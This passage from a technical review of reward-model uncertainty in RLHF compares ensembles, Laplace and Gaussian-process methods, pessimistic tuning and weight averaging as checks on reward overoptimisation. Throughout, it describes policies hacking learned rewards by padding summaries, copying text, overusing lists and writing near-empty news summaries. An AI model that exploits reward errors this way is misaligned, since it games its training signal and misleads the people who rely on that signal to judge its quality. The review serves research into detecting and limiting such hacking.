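On the Reddit summaries, best-of-n with the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent with the original reward model. PPO without a KL penalty also produced good summaries, although the policy had moved far from the data. It generally matched or exceeded DPO and two related methods. On IMDB film reviews, where the true reward is known, it scored significantly higher than the alternatives.

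Xu and colleagues argue from these results that a KL penalty is often too pessimistic, because it penalises distance from the reference policy even where the reward is accurate. Coste and colleagues, however, still needed a small KL penalty with their ensembles. The difference may lie in how each method finds errors. PET searches for responses that its reward model overestimates and corrects those estimates, whereas an ensemble can flag an error only if its members disagree. Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-n with the pessimistic model does about as well as best-of-n with any other reward model, provided that the labelled data cover the responses the other model would select. This guarantee does not apply to a policy that finds a kind of response outside the data.

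### The policy tests side by side

| Study | Methods | Optimiser | Judge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | Mean, minimum and variance penalty, five models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters | Best-of-n, PPO | Gold model, 7 billion | Minimum and variance penalty stopped overoptimisation in best-of-n, but needed a small KL penalty in PPO. The mean overoptimised in best-of-n with noisy labels |
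| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Laplace deduction, ensemble mean and both together, 70 million | Best-of-n | Gold model, 7 billion | Each beat a single model, and the combination beat the ensemble mean |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Three separate models, shared transformer or adapters, 7 billion | Best-of-n, PPO | GPT-4 | Ensembles beat a single model. Mean and standard-deviation penalty did about equally well |
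| Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024 | Last-layer deduction and AdvPO, 7 billion, against an ensemble of three 3-billion models | PPO | Gold model, 13 billion; GPT-4 with human annotators | Both beat the ensemble. AdvPO did best, with much of its gain on summaries due to reference responses |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Overlap deduction against three ensemble rules, 8 billion | PPO | GPT-4o-mini | Overlap deduction had the highest peak. Ensembles delayed the decline but hardly raised the peak |
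| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Pessimistic tuning of the reward model, no uncertainty estimate | Best-of-n, PPO without KL penalty | Comparison with human-written summaries; true reward on IMDB | Win rate in best-of-n rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. PPO did well far from the data |

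## Errors that all ensemble members share

Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty can catch an overestimate that all ensemble members share, because the members do not disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors, even in ensembles whose members started from different pretrained models.

### What averaging cannot remove

Suppose that each member's error has an average of zero and a variance of s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The error of the mean of K members then has variance

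s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

At a correlation of 0.8, five members reduce the variance to 0.84 of one member's and 50 members reduce it only to 0.804, and no number of members can bring it below 0.8.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a matching formula for the expected variance among the members' scores, s²(1 − ρ)(K − 1)/K. This variance and the variance of the mean's error, v, add up to s², so any error variance that remains in the mean does not show up as disagreement among the members. The paper also derives an upper limit of √(2v log n) on how far best-of-n overestimates its selected response on average, assuming the error's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The table uses s = 1 and n = 1,000.

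| Members | Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Limit on overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.66 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.41 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.804 | 0.196 | 3.33 |

A larger λ would compensate for the low disagreement only if the shared errors were largest where the members disagree most, which is not guaranteed. If ten members all score a padded answer at 3, the answer may be worth 3, or it may be worth 0 and all ten may be wrong by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores cannot distinguish such cases without outside evidence or further assumptions.

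*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves how fast an ensemble's average converges when its members come from one distribution of training runs, such as runs with different seeds. The average converges to the mean of that distribution, so an error that all the runs share remains.

In practice, the members' errors seem to be highly correlated. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four learned judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. They measured the errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by all four, so the true correlation may be lower.

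### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each version five times on each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They grouped these into ensembles of five whose members differed either in the pretraining seed or only in the fine-tuning seed.

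The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another for the third. The policies were a 770-million-parameter T5 for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for conversations.

The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. The 25 largest averaged 71.4 per cent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often disagreed about which of many responses was best. When scoring the same 64 summaries, two of the largest models with different pretraining gave the top score to the same summary in 26 per cent of cases, and two with the same pretraining did so in 43 per cent.

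Selecting summaries by reward also exposed overestimates. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own reward was 2.21 higher than for a single sample. The increase averaged 1.96 under other models with the same pretraining and 1.68 under models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half of the overestimate that models with different pretraining did. The full overestimate may be larger, since all the models were trained on the same comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less similar, most of all when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining differed.

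### Results for the two kinds of ensemble

The main judge was a still larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preference data. The table shows how often this judge preferred the best-of-n response to one from the original policy, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for conversations. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

| Task | Reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
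|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Conversations | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Conversations | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Conversations | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

How the ensemble members were trained mattered more than how their scores were combined. For ensembles of the largest models, each pretrained with a different seed, the win rate on summaries was 90.0 per cent with the mean score, 89.5 per cent with the mean minus the standard deviation and 88.3 per cent with the minimum. The two more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with the smallest models.

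Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty. The next table gives the judge's average reward for Reddit summaries at the two weakest penalties, again with the mean score.

| Reward model size | KL coefficient | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
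|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

A lower reward at 0.01 than at 0.03 is a sign of overoptimisation. This drop occurred with every kind of reward model at the smallest size, but at the middle size only with single models and with ensembles that shared their pretraining. At the largest size, this judge's scores did not drop on summaries, and on conversations they dropped only slightly, and only with single models.

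PaLM 2-Large, which was not trained on the preference data, served as a second judge and compared responses from policies trained with the largest reward models. It also rated the ensembles' policies above those of single models, but unlike the first judge, it gave lower win rates as the policies moved further from their starting point. A judge trained on the same comparisons as the reward models probably shares some of their errors.

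On the news summaries, ensembles helped only slightly, and the pretraining seed made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same simple strategy of writing very little.

### Flaws the members had in common

To see what the policies had learned, Eisenstein and colleagues picked out five changes in their responses and measured them during training. They compared a policy trained on the mean of an ensemble with different pretraining seeds with policies trained on its members:

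- **Lists:** About half of the assistant's answers became lists, compared with about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses in the labels.
- **Length:** Reddit summaries became twice as long. Annotators had preferred longer summaries, but only slightly longer ones.
- **Copying:** The longest passage that the Reddit summaries copied from the post also doubled in length.
- **Brevity:** News summaries became much shorter, which leaves fewer statements that could be wrong.
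- **Missing numbers:** News summaries also contained fewer figures.

The labels help explain the errors involving length and copying, because annotators slightly favoured both and the reward models extended the trend far beyond the labelled examples. The labels don't explain the error involving lists, which were no more common among preferred responses. That error may come from another factor the members shared, such as the T5 architecture or the pretraining text.

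The test used the mean of the members' predictions, so it doesn't show what a penalty for disagreement would have done. Only three of the five members drove lists up to about half of all answers, so a penalty might have reduced the number of lists. But all five encouraged the short news summaries, so there was little disagreement to penalize.

### Why Coste and colleagues found so little overoptimisation

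Coste and colleagues stopped overoptimisation altogether by combining ensembles with a small KL penalty, even though the ensemble members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Coste and colleagues used smaller reward models, but in the other study the smallest models were the easiest to exploit. Small models with the same pretraining also agreed with each other more often than large ones did. Models with 220 million parameters picked the same summary out of 64 in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for models with 3 billion.

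The choice of judge explains more. Coste and colleagues used their gold model to label the training data as well as to judge the results, so its preferences defined the true reward. If the gold model overrated lists, a reward model that learned to do the same would have made no error in that experiment. Measured overoptimisation was likewise lower with the T5 judge, which was trained on the same labels as the reward models, than with PaLM 2.

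Tasks with checkable answers let researchers measure accuracy without relying on a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several language models evaluated a policy's solutions to school mathematics problems, and their combined judgement served as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single evaluator.

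Label noise probably contributed too. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels at random, which doesn't favour any kind of response, whereas human annotators may all lean towards longer answers. Ensemble members disagreed with each other much more when labels were flipped, from the start of PPO, as one would expect if noise made their errors more independent. The ensembles also worked with clean labels, but best-of-n was a weak test there because Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation hard to observe without noise. A run with 35 per cent of the labels flipped gave similar results to the main one.

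Coste and colleagues optimised further in best-of-n, using up to 12,500 samples where Eisenstein and colleagues used 64. But in reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in Coste and colleagues' longest run, and used a learning rate five times as high. They also object to measuring results at successive points in a single run, because a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that KL divergence.

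The judge therefore seems the most likely main reason, followed by label noise. Training the same ensembles on human labels and on gold-model labels would separate their effects, but neither study did this.

### More varied members

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds achieved best-of-n win rates one to four percentage points higher than ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Pretraining five language models is far too expensive for most engineers, so Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models. Models that also differ in architecture and training text might share fewer errors, but this is not guaranteed. When 15 language models answered questions on Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority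 vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

An approach that needs less compute is to train low-rank adapters to differ from one another. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stack the adapters' input matrices into one and train for a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two adapters that each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. This makes the adapters respond to different features of the input, but their predictions can still be wrong in the same way.

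With a reward model based on Llama 2, the diversity term raised accuracy from 71.0 to 72.0 per cent and lowered the reported ECE from 0.496 to 0.485. These values can't be ECE as usually defined, because at this accuracy a predictor that always gave 0.5 would have an ECE of about 0.2, and one that was always certain would have about 0.3. The disagreement between ensemble members during policy training is more informative. In the ordinary adapter ensemble, it rose quickly at first and then hardly distinguished good responses from overoptimised ones, whereas in the diverse ensemble it kept rising gradually.

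Zhai and colleagues found that a policy trained on the mean reward clearly overoptimised, even with diverse adapters. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean stopped this in the summarisation task, over four seeds, and the gold reward ended well above that of ordinary RLHF. But they did not report results for the same penalty with ordinary adapters, so the improvement can't be attributed to the diversity term. The gold model had also relabelled the training data for this task, so scoring the policy with it would not reveal errors that the reward models learned from those labels.

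### Averaging weights and choosing among judges

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models and average their weights into one, so scoring a response takes no more computation than with an ordinary reward model. They report that, on a summarisation task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

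Weight averaging gives a large gain, but it can't combine models with different pretraining. *WARM* relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights still perform well when their weights are linearly interpolated, and averaging works because of this. Averaging leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement between members to subtract. It also doesn't remove errors the members share. For example, averaging the weights of a linear head gives exactly the mean of the members' rewards, so the formula with ρ still applies.

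Afrin and Shihab tested several ways of combining five learned judges for best-of-32 selection on school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. A small language model wrote the solutions, and at least one of the 32 was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The single judge that had looked best beforehand selected a correct solution for 9 problems, the mean of all five judges for 12, and the minimum and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each. None of the differences from the mean was statistically reliable. Compared with the average single judge, however, using all five slightly improved the selected solutions and clearly reduced the overestimates.

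One proposed method measures shared error with two outside judges. Each judge's score is subtracted from the ensemble's score. If the judges' mistakes are independent of each other and of the ensemble's, the covariance between the two differences equals the variance of the ensemble's error, including the shared part. On real data, the method needed far more than the 80 pairs of responses available, perhaps 100,000. Suitable judges are also hard to find, since the rankings that two judges from different model families gave to open-ended responses had a correlation of −0.21.

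### Laplace models and Gaussian processes on shared features

A Laplace approximation or a Gaussian process can in principle flag a response that every ensemble member overestimates, because its uncertainty estimate doesn't depend on disagreement between members. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that ensembles miss such responses because all the members extrapolate alike far from the labelled data, and that dropout and epistemic neural networks may fail in the same way. They suggest methods that represent distance from the labelled data, including Gaussian processes, but leave them to future work.

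A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel may help with the overlong summaries, because it becomes uncertain far from the labelled lengths. A Laplace approximation on a linear head would help less, because its uncertainty grows no faster than the reward. Neither would help much with the lists, because about 8 per cent of the labelled responses already had that format and only the proportion of lists had changed. Both methods also still miss differences that the fixed features do not represent, and treat any bias in the labels as evidence about the reward.

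Existing experiments don't show whether Bayesian uncertainty detects errors that all ensemble members share. Yang and colleagues improved best-of-n by subtracting a penalty based on Laplace uncertainty from the reward, and the last-layer uncertainty of Zhang, Ton and colleagues tracked the gap between predicted and gold reward better than a small ensemble did. But both studies used a gold model as the judge and did not check for flaws like those above, and no published experiment seems to have trained a language policy on a Gaussian-process reward. A researcher could test the question directly by fitting a Laplace head or a Gaussian process to the features of the 15 released T5 models, using the same comparisons, and checking whether the uncertainty rises on the summaries that all five ensemble members overestimated.

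## Why better calibration often leaves the policy no better

A penalty on disagreement doesn't apply to errors that every ensemble member shares. But a better-calibrated predictor can fail to improve the policy for other reasons. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, for instance, averaging five reward models improved the negative log-likelihood (NLL), but the policy trained on the average had a lower peak than the policy trained on a single model. *RewardUQ* can't explain why because it doesn't include policy training.

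Better calibration can fail to improve the policy for six reasons. Some concern what calibration measures, and others concern the algorithm that trains or selects the policy.

### Rescaling keeps the order

Suppose a reward predictor is overconfident. When it scores one response four points above another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.98 that annotators will prefer the first, but they prefer it only 88 per cent of the time. Dividing every reward by 2 reduces the gap to two points and the probability to 0.88, so the ECE on such pairs drops from 0.10 to zero. But best-of-n still picks the same responses, as with Gao and colleagues' recalibration, because dividing by 2 doesn't change their order.

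In training with a KL penalty, the division does have an effect, but an engineer can get the same effect without recalibrating anything. Hahami and colleagues start from the standard formula for the best possible policy under this penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The best policy depends on the rewards only through the ratio r/β, so halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. Suppose the starting policy writes two responses equally often and their rewards differ by four points. At β = 1, the best policy writes the higher-scoring response 55 times as often as the other. Halving the rewards or setting β to 2 reduces this to 7.4 times. An engineer who tunes β by looking at the final policy should therefore arrive at the same policy with or without recalibration.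 GRPO standardises rewards, which cancels any constant factor.

This argument covers only corrections that are the same for all responses to a prompt. Correcting legal questions and poems separately would not change which responses best-of-n selects, because it only compares responses to the same prompt. In PPO, separate corrections would change how much each kind of prompt contributes to training. Rescaling can also matter if the reward includes a deduction for uncertainty, as in r − λu, where r is the predicted reward and u is its uncertainty. Halving r but not u doubles the deduction's relative weight, which may reverse the order of two responses.

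### Averages and extremes

The ECE is an average over many comparisons, whereas optimisation looks for the single highest score. Take again the predictor that overrates one response in 1,000 enough to beat every good one. These errors add at most about 0.002 to the ECE on random pairs, but the chance that best-of-n returns one of them, 1 − 0.999ⁿ, grows quickly with n:

| n | Chance of returning an overrated response |
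|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 12,500 | Almost 100% |

A second predictor ranks every response correctly but is overconfident throughout, with an ECE of 0.10. Its calibration error is 50 times as large as the first predictor's, yet it finds the best of 1,000 responses every time, while the first returns a bad response for most prompts.

An ordinary calibration test would hardly detect the rare errors, since 1,000 random comparisons contain about two of them. Foldager, Hansen and colleagues (2023) calculate how noisy a related test is in *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization*. If a perfect predictor gives each value a probability p of falling below some threshold, the share of N test values that fall below it has variance p(1 − p)/N. At p = 0.5 and N = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.016, eight times the largest effect the rare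 errors can have.

The confident-false rate in *RewardUQ* is closer to what matters for a policy, but it is also a share of all comparisons, so the rare errors could raise it by no more than 0.2 percentage points. A deduction for uncertainty could still keep the policy away from these errors if u were large for exactly the responses where they occur, but none of these averages shows whether it is. The averages are a better guide when the optimisation is mild, as the first row of the table suggests.

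### Old labels and new responses

Calibration tests use responses that annotators have labelled. During training, the policy starts producing responses that nobody has labelled, and the predictor's calibration on those may be quite different. A test on the labelled responses can even rank predictors in the wrong order.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows such a reversal for accuracy. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs written by the starting policy and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, labelled all the pairs and so supplied the gold reward. The policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B.

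| Share of training prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A test on the existing dataset would favour the last model, which is the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained poorly and tended to hack the reward when the reward model, like this one, was accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's responses. The mixture with 75 per cent of the policy's own responses looks like a good compromise, since it loses only 0.4 points on those responses and gains 10 on UltraFeedback.

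The experiment did not measure ECE, but a predictor that becomes less accurate on new responses without becoming less confident also becomes miscalibrated. The comparisons came from the starting policy, so they too go out of date as training proceeds. Annotators can label new responses during training, as the simulated expert did for Lindner and colleagues' robots, but each round requires more labels. Without new labels, the only protection is an uncertainty estimate that rises on the new responses, and good calibration on the old ones does not guarantee that it will.

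### Penalties that compensate for bad scaling

If a predictor's uncertainty is four times too small for every response, an engineer who tunes λ for the best policy will choose a λ four times as large, so the deduction λu will be the same as with correctly scaled uncertainty. If the deduction uses the variance, λ has to be 16 times as large. Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked, so the scale of u mattered little in their experiments even when λ was fixed.

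A KL penalty can hide differences between uncertainty methods in another way, by shrinking the effect of reward errors on the policy. By the formula for the best policy, overestimating a response's reward by three points multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by exp(3/β), which is about 400 at β = 0.5 but only 1.35 at β = 10. A strong KL penalty leaves the uncertainty deduction little to correct, so a well-calibrated deduction produces nearly the same policy as a bad one or none. If the strength of the caution depends on β, as Hahami and colleagues propose, a strong KL penalty also reduces their cautious reward to the plain mean.

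The KL penalty is an imperfect substitute because it limits real improvements as much as apparent ones that come from reward model errors. At β = 10, the relative probability of a response that is truly three points better also rises by a factor of only 1.35. This may be why Coste and colleagues got a better policy from an ensemble with a small KL penalty than from a single reward model with a large one.

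Tuning λ can correct the scale of the uncertainty estimates only if they are off by the same factor for all responses. Suppose that lists and long answers are both overrated by three points, with an estimated uncertainty of 0.5 for lists and 1 for long answers. Setting λ = 6 removes the error for lists but deducts six points from long answers, twice as much as it should. Setting λ = 3 corrects the long answers but leaves lists overrated by 1.5 points. Tuning also requires a reliable measure of the policy's quality. The gold reward provides one in a synthetic experiment, but an engineer with only a few human labels may have to choose λ without being able to check it, and then the scale of the uncertainty matters.

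### Policies that hardly depend on the reward

On most of the offline benchmarks that Shin and colleagues tested, replacing the true rewards with a constant barely hurt the policy. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 policies with five offline algorithms, using three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every step, a random number between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On several sets of Hopper recordings, these policies did much better than the recorded behaviour, and a few outperformed policies trained on the true reward.

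Li, Misra and colleagues' explanation is that offline algorithms are pessimistic about situations the recordings do not cover, and that recordings often stop when something goes wrong. For example, suppose Hopper falls after 200 steps in one recording and keeps going for 1,000 in another. When training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the transitions that mark the end of an episode, so the data do not show what follows a fall. A pessimistic algorithm assigns the lowest possible reward, say −1, to every missing step.

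| Recorded reward per step | Total if Hopper stays upright | Total if it falls at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −800 |
| Reversed true reward of −0.5 | −500 | −900 |

A policy trained on either reward learns to stay upright, although neither reward encourages it. In most of the Hopper recordings, longer episodes also have higher true returns, so a policy that stays upright does well at the real task.

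Li, Misra and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the recorded reward subject to the constraint that the policy stays within the situations covered by the data. If every policy that does so is nearly optimal for the true task, a wrong reward can do little harm. To measure how far a dataset has this property, they suggest training policies on the three wrong rewards, taking the lowest true return among them, J_worst, and computing

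J* / (J* − J_worst)

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If J* is 100, a worst return of 80 gives a value of 5 and a worst return of 20 gives 1.25. For the expert recordings of Hopper and of a two-legged walking robot, the value was infinite with one of the algorithms, meaning that even the worst wrong reward cost nothing.

The effect disappears when the data allow many ways of staying within the situations they cover. All HalfCheetah episodes last exactly 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality, and in most cases policies trained on wrong rewards did no better than plain imitation of the recordings. Shin and colleagues likewise found that random HalfCheetah recordings were among the few for which the reward mattered. Recordings made by a mixture of policies on Hopper and the walking robot also required better rewards. The algorithm matters too, since conservative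 Q-learning failed almost completely on the walking robot when the rewards were wrong.

Results on robot manipulation were similar. For each of 15 tasks, such as pushing an object or opening a drawer, Li, Misra and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted controller and 100 runs of the same controller with random disturbances. The two algorithms with the strongest theoretical pessimism generally matched or beat imitation when trained on wrong rewards. But imitation often beat policies trained on the true reward, so these tasks are a poor test of any reward predictor.

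On data like these, a perfectly calibrated predictor and a useless one can lead to equally good policies. Li, Misra and colleagues therefore recommend including wrong rewards as a control in every offline benchmark. The effect requires a fixed set of recordings and an algorithm that avoids behaviour outside it. Online algorithms such as PPO generate new behaviour as they learn, so reward errors affect them more.

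### Accurate rewards that train slowly

PPO and similar algorithms learn from differences between the rewards of responses that the policy writes. If those responses all get nearly the same reward, the policy hardly changes, even if the predictor ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the predicted reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It is unrelated to disagreement between ensemble members, since even a single reward model has it.

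They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Suppose the policy writes three responses equally often, and their true rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A reward model that scores them at 0.5004, 0.5000 and 0.4996 has perfect accuracy, but its reward variance is a million times smaller than that of the true reward. This makes the lower limit on training time 100 times higher. The gradient is small at the start, and Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives of the training objective are also small.

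Recalibration can make this problem worse. Dividing an overconfident model's rewards by 2 cuts the reward variance to a quarter, which multiplies the lower limit on training time by about 1.6. Engineers usually normalise rewards before training, which undoes the change. But normalisation can't help when a model assigns very different rewards to responses the policy never writes and nearly equal rewards to those it does.

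Conversely, a second theorem shows that a reward model can rank almost every pair wrongly and still raise the true reward quickly if it scores one good response far above everything else, because the policy soon learns to write that response. The only other condition is that the starting policy already writes it often enough.

Razin and colleagues used the five reward models in the table above and a sixth, which they built from the gold reward by shrinking the differences between responses' rewards while keeping the responses in the same order. They trained Pythia-2.8B three times with each model, using a simpler relative of PPO. After normalisation, the reward variance was 0.63 for the model trained only on the policy's own responses, 0.31 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback responses and 0.11 for the sixth model. Although the sixth model was perfectly accurate, training on it raised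 the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For roughly the first two passes over the training prompts, training on some learned models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26.

The next table gives the correlation of three properties with the increase in gold reward after one pass.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the increase in gold reward |
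|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy on both kinds of response | 0.94 |

The negative correlation for accuracy comes partly from the experiment's design, because one of only six models was built to be accurate but to improve the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy and progress are not necessarily negatively related in general. The last row is more informative because it suggests that accuracy helps once the rewards are far enough apart.

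In a less artificial test, Razin and colleagues trained several language models of up to 3 billion parameters with each of four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores were 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4. No reward model was best for all the policies, and the most accurate one was not always the most effective. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward being optimized, but no matching increase in the gold reward.

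These results are more about how fast the policy improves than how good it is in the end. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes could fall. Accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence. The theorem about badly ranked rewards assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. Reward variance doesn't matter for best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

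Razin and colleagues add that combining several reward models can reduce the risk of low reward variance. An ensemble could therefore train a better policy than a single model for a reason unrelated to its uncertainty estimates.

### Calibration and regret in Bayesian optimisation

Few studies of reward predictors vary calibration on its own and then measure the policy, but researchers have done this in the related problem of Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation searches for the lowest value of a function that takes a lot of time or money to evaluate, such as the error rate of a neural network as its training settings change. A predictor, called the surrogate, estimates the function's value at each point and the uncertainty of that estimate. An acquisition function uses both to choose the next point, and the experimenter evaluates the function there and updates the surrogate with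 the result.

This differs from reward optimisation in two important ways. The experimenter learns the true value at every chosen point, and so corrects any exploited error at the next step. High uncertainty also makes a point more attractive instead of less, because its true value might be high.

Foldager and colleagues compared four surrogates on standard test functions with one to ten inputs. They ran each surrogate 1,000 times, starting each run with 10 random points and adding 90 chosen ones. Regret is the gap between the best point found and the true optimum, in standardised units. Calibration error is the mean squared gap between stated and observed probabilities, so an error of 0.017 corresponds to a typical gap of 13 percentage points. Recalibration adjusted each surrogate's probabilities during the run, using the points already evaluated.

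| Surrogate | Calibration error | After recalibration | Regret | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.0013 | 0.0012 |
| Ensemble | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.0022 | 0.0038 |
| Random forest | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.0316 | 0.0396 |
| Mean-field network | 0.119 | 0.078 | 0.561 | 0.586 |

Recalibration lowered the calibration error of every surrogate, but regret rose slightly for three of the four and hardly changed for the Gaussian process. These changes were small relative to the variation between runs. The mean-field network did worse than random search, which had a regret of 0.301.

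Foldager and colleagues conclude that the choice of model family matters more than calibration. Before recalibration, the four families rank in the same order by calibration error as by regret, and over all runs together, the correlation between regret and the calibration error measured on random points was 0.28. Within each of the first three families, however, the correlation was close to zero (between −0.04 and 0.07), and for the mean-field network it was −0.23. The overall correlation thus comes mostly from differences between the families. For example, the mean-field network is both badly calibrated and bad at finding the optimum.

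A comparison of reward predictors can mislead in the same way. If Gaussian processes have lower ECE than dropout and the policies trained on them are also better, the improvement may come from better mean predictions or a different response to unfamiliar inputs rather than from better calibration.

To test the effect of calibration directly, Foldager and colleagues multiplied every surrogate's standard deviation by a constant between 0.01 and 100. Small changes did little harm, but regret rose quickly once the calibration error exceeded about 0.08, which corresponds to a typical gap of 28 percentage points. For the same calibration error, overconfident surrogates generally did better than underconfident ones, because very high uncertainty turns the search into random sampling. With a reward penalty, underconfidence may well be the safer error, because overconfidence leaves exploited errors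 unpenalised and no new evaluation corrects them.

Recalibration can also fail when there are too few points to calibrate on. By the variance formula given earlier, 100 points determine an observed share near one half only to within about 5 percentage points, and making the estimate ten times as precise requires 100 times as many points. The points are also chosen rather than sampled at random. When Foldager and colleagues tuned a network that recognises handwritten digits, recalibration raised the calibration error on a large independent test set from 0.019 to 0.041 for the Gaussian process and from 0.052 to 0.064 for the ensemble. A reward predictor with a few hundred labels faces the same difficulty.

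*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) compared more kinds of surrogate on a wider range of problems. The surrogates included Gaussian processes, ensembles, a linearised Laplace approximation and networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their ranking changed from problem to problem. Gaussian processes did well overall but poorly on problems with many inputs. The best surrogate for those problems was an infinitely wide Bayesian network, which is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a kernel derived from a neural network. Its kernel is fixed, so it needs little data to work well.

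Ensembles did surprisingly badly in Li, Rudner and Wilson's tests, although they nearly matched Gaussian processes in Foldager and colleagues' tests. Li, Rudner and Wilson attribute the failure to lack of data, because ensembles improved considerably when the search could evaluate many more points. The Laplace approximation also did poorly on the artificial test functions with a single objective. Both results suggest that rankings from large photograph collections may not hold for reward predictors with few labels.

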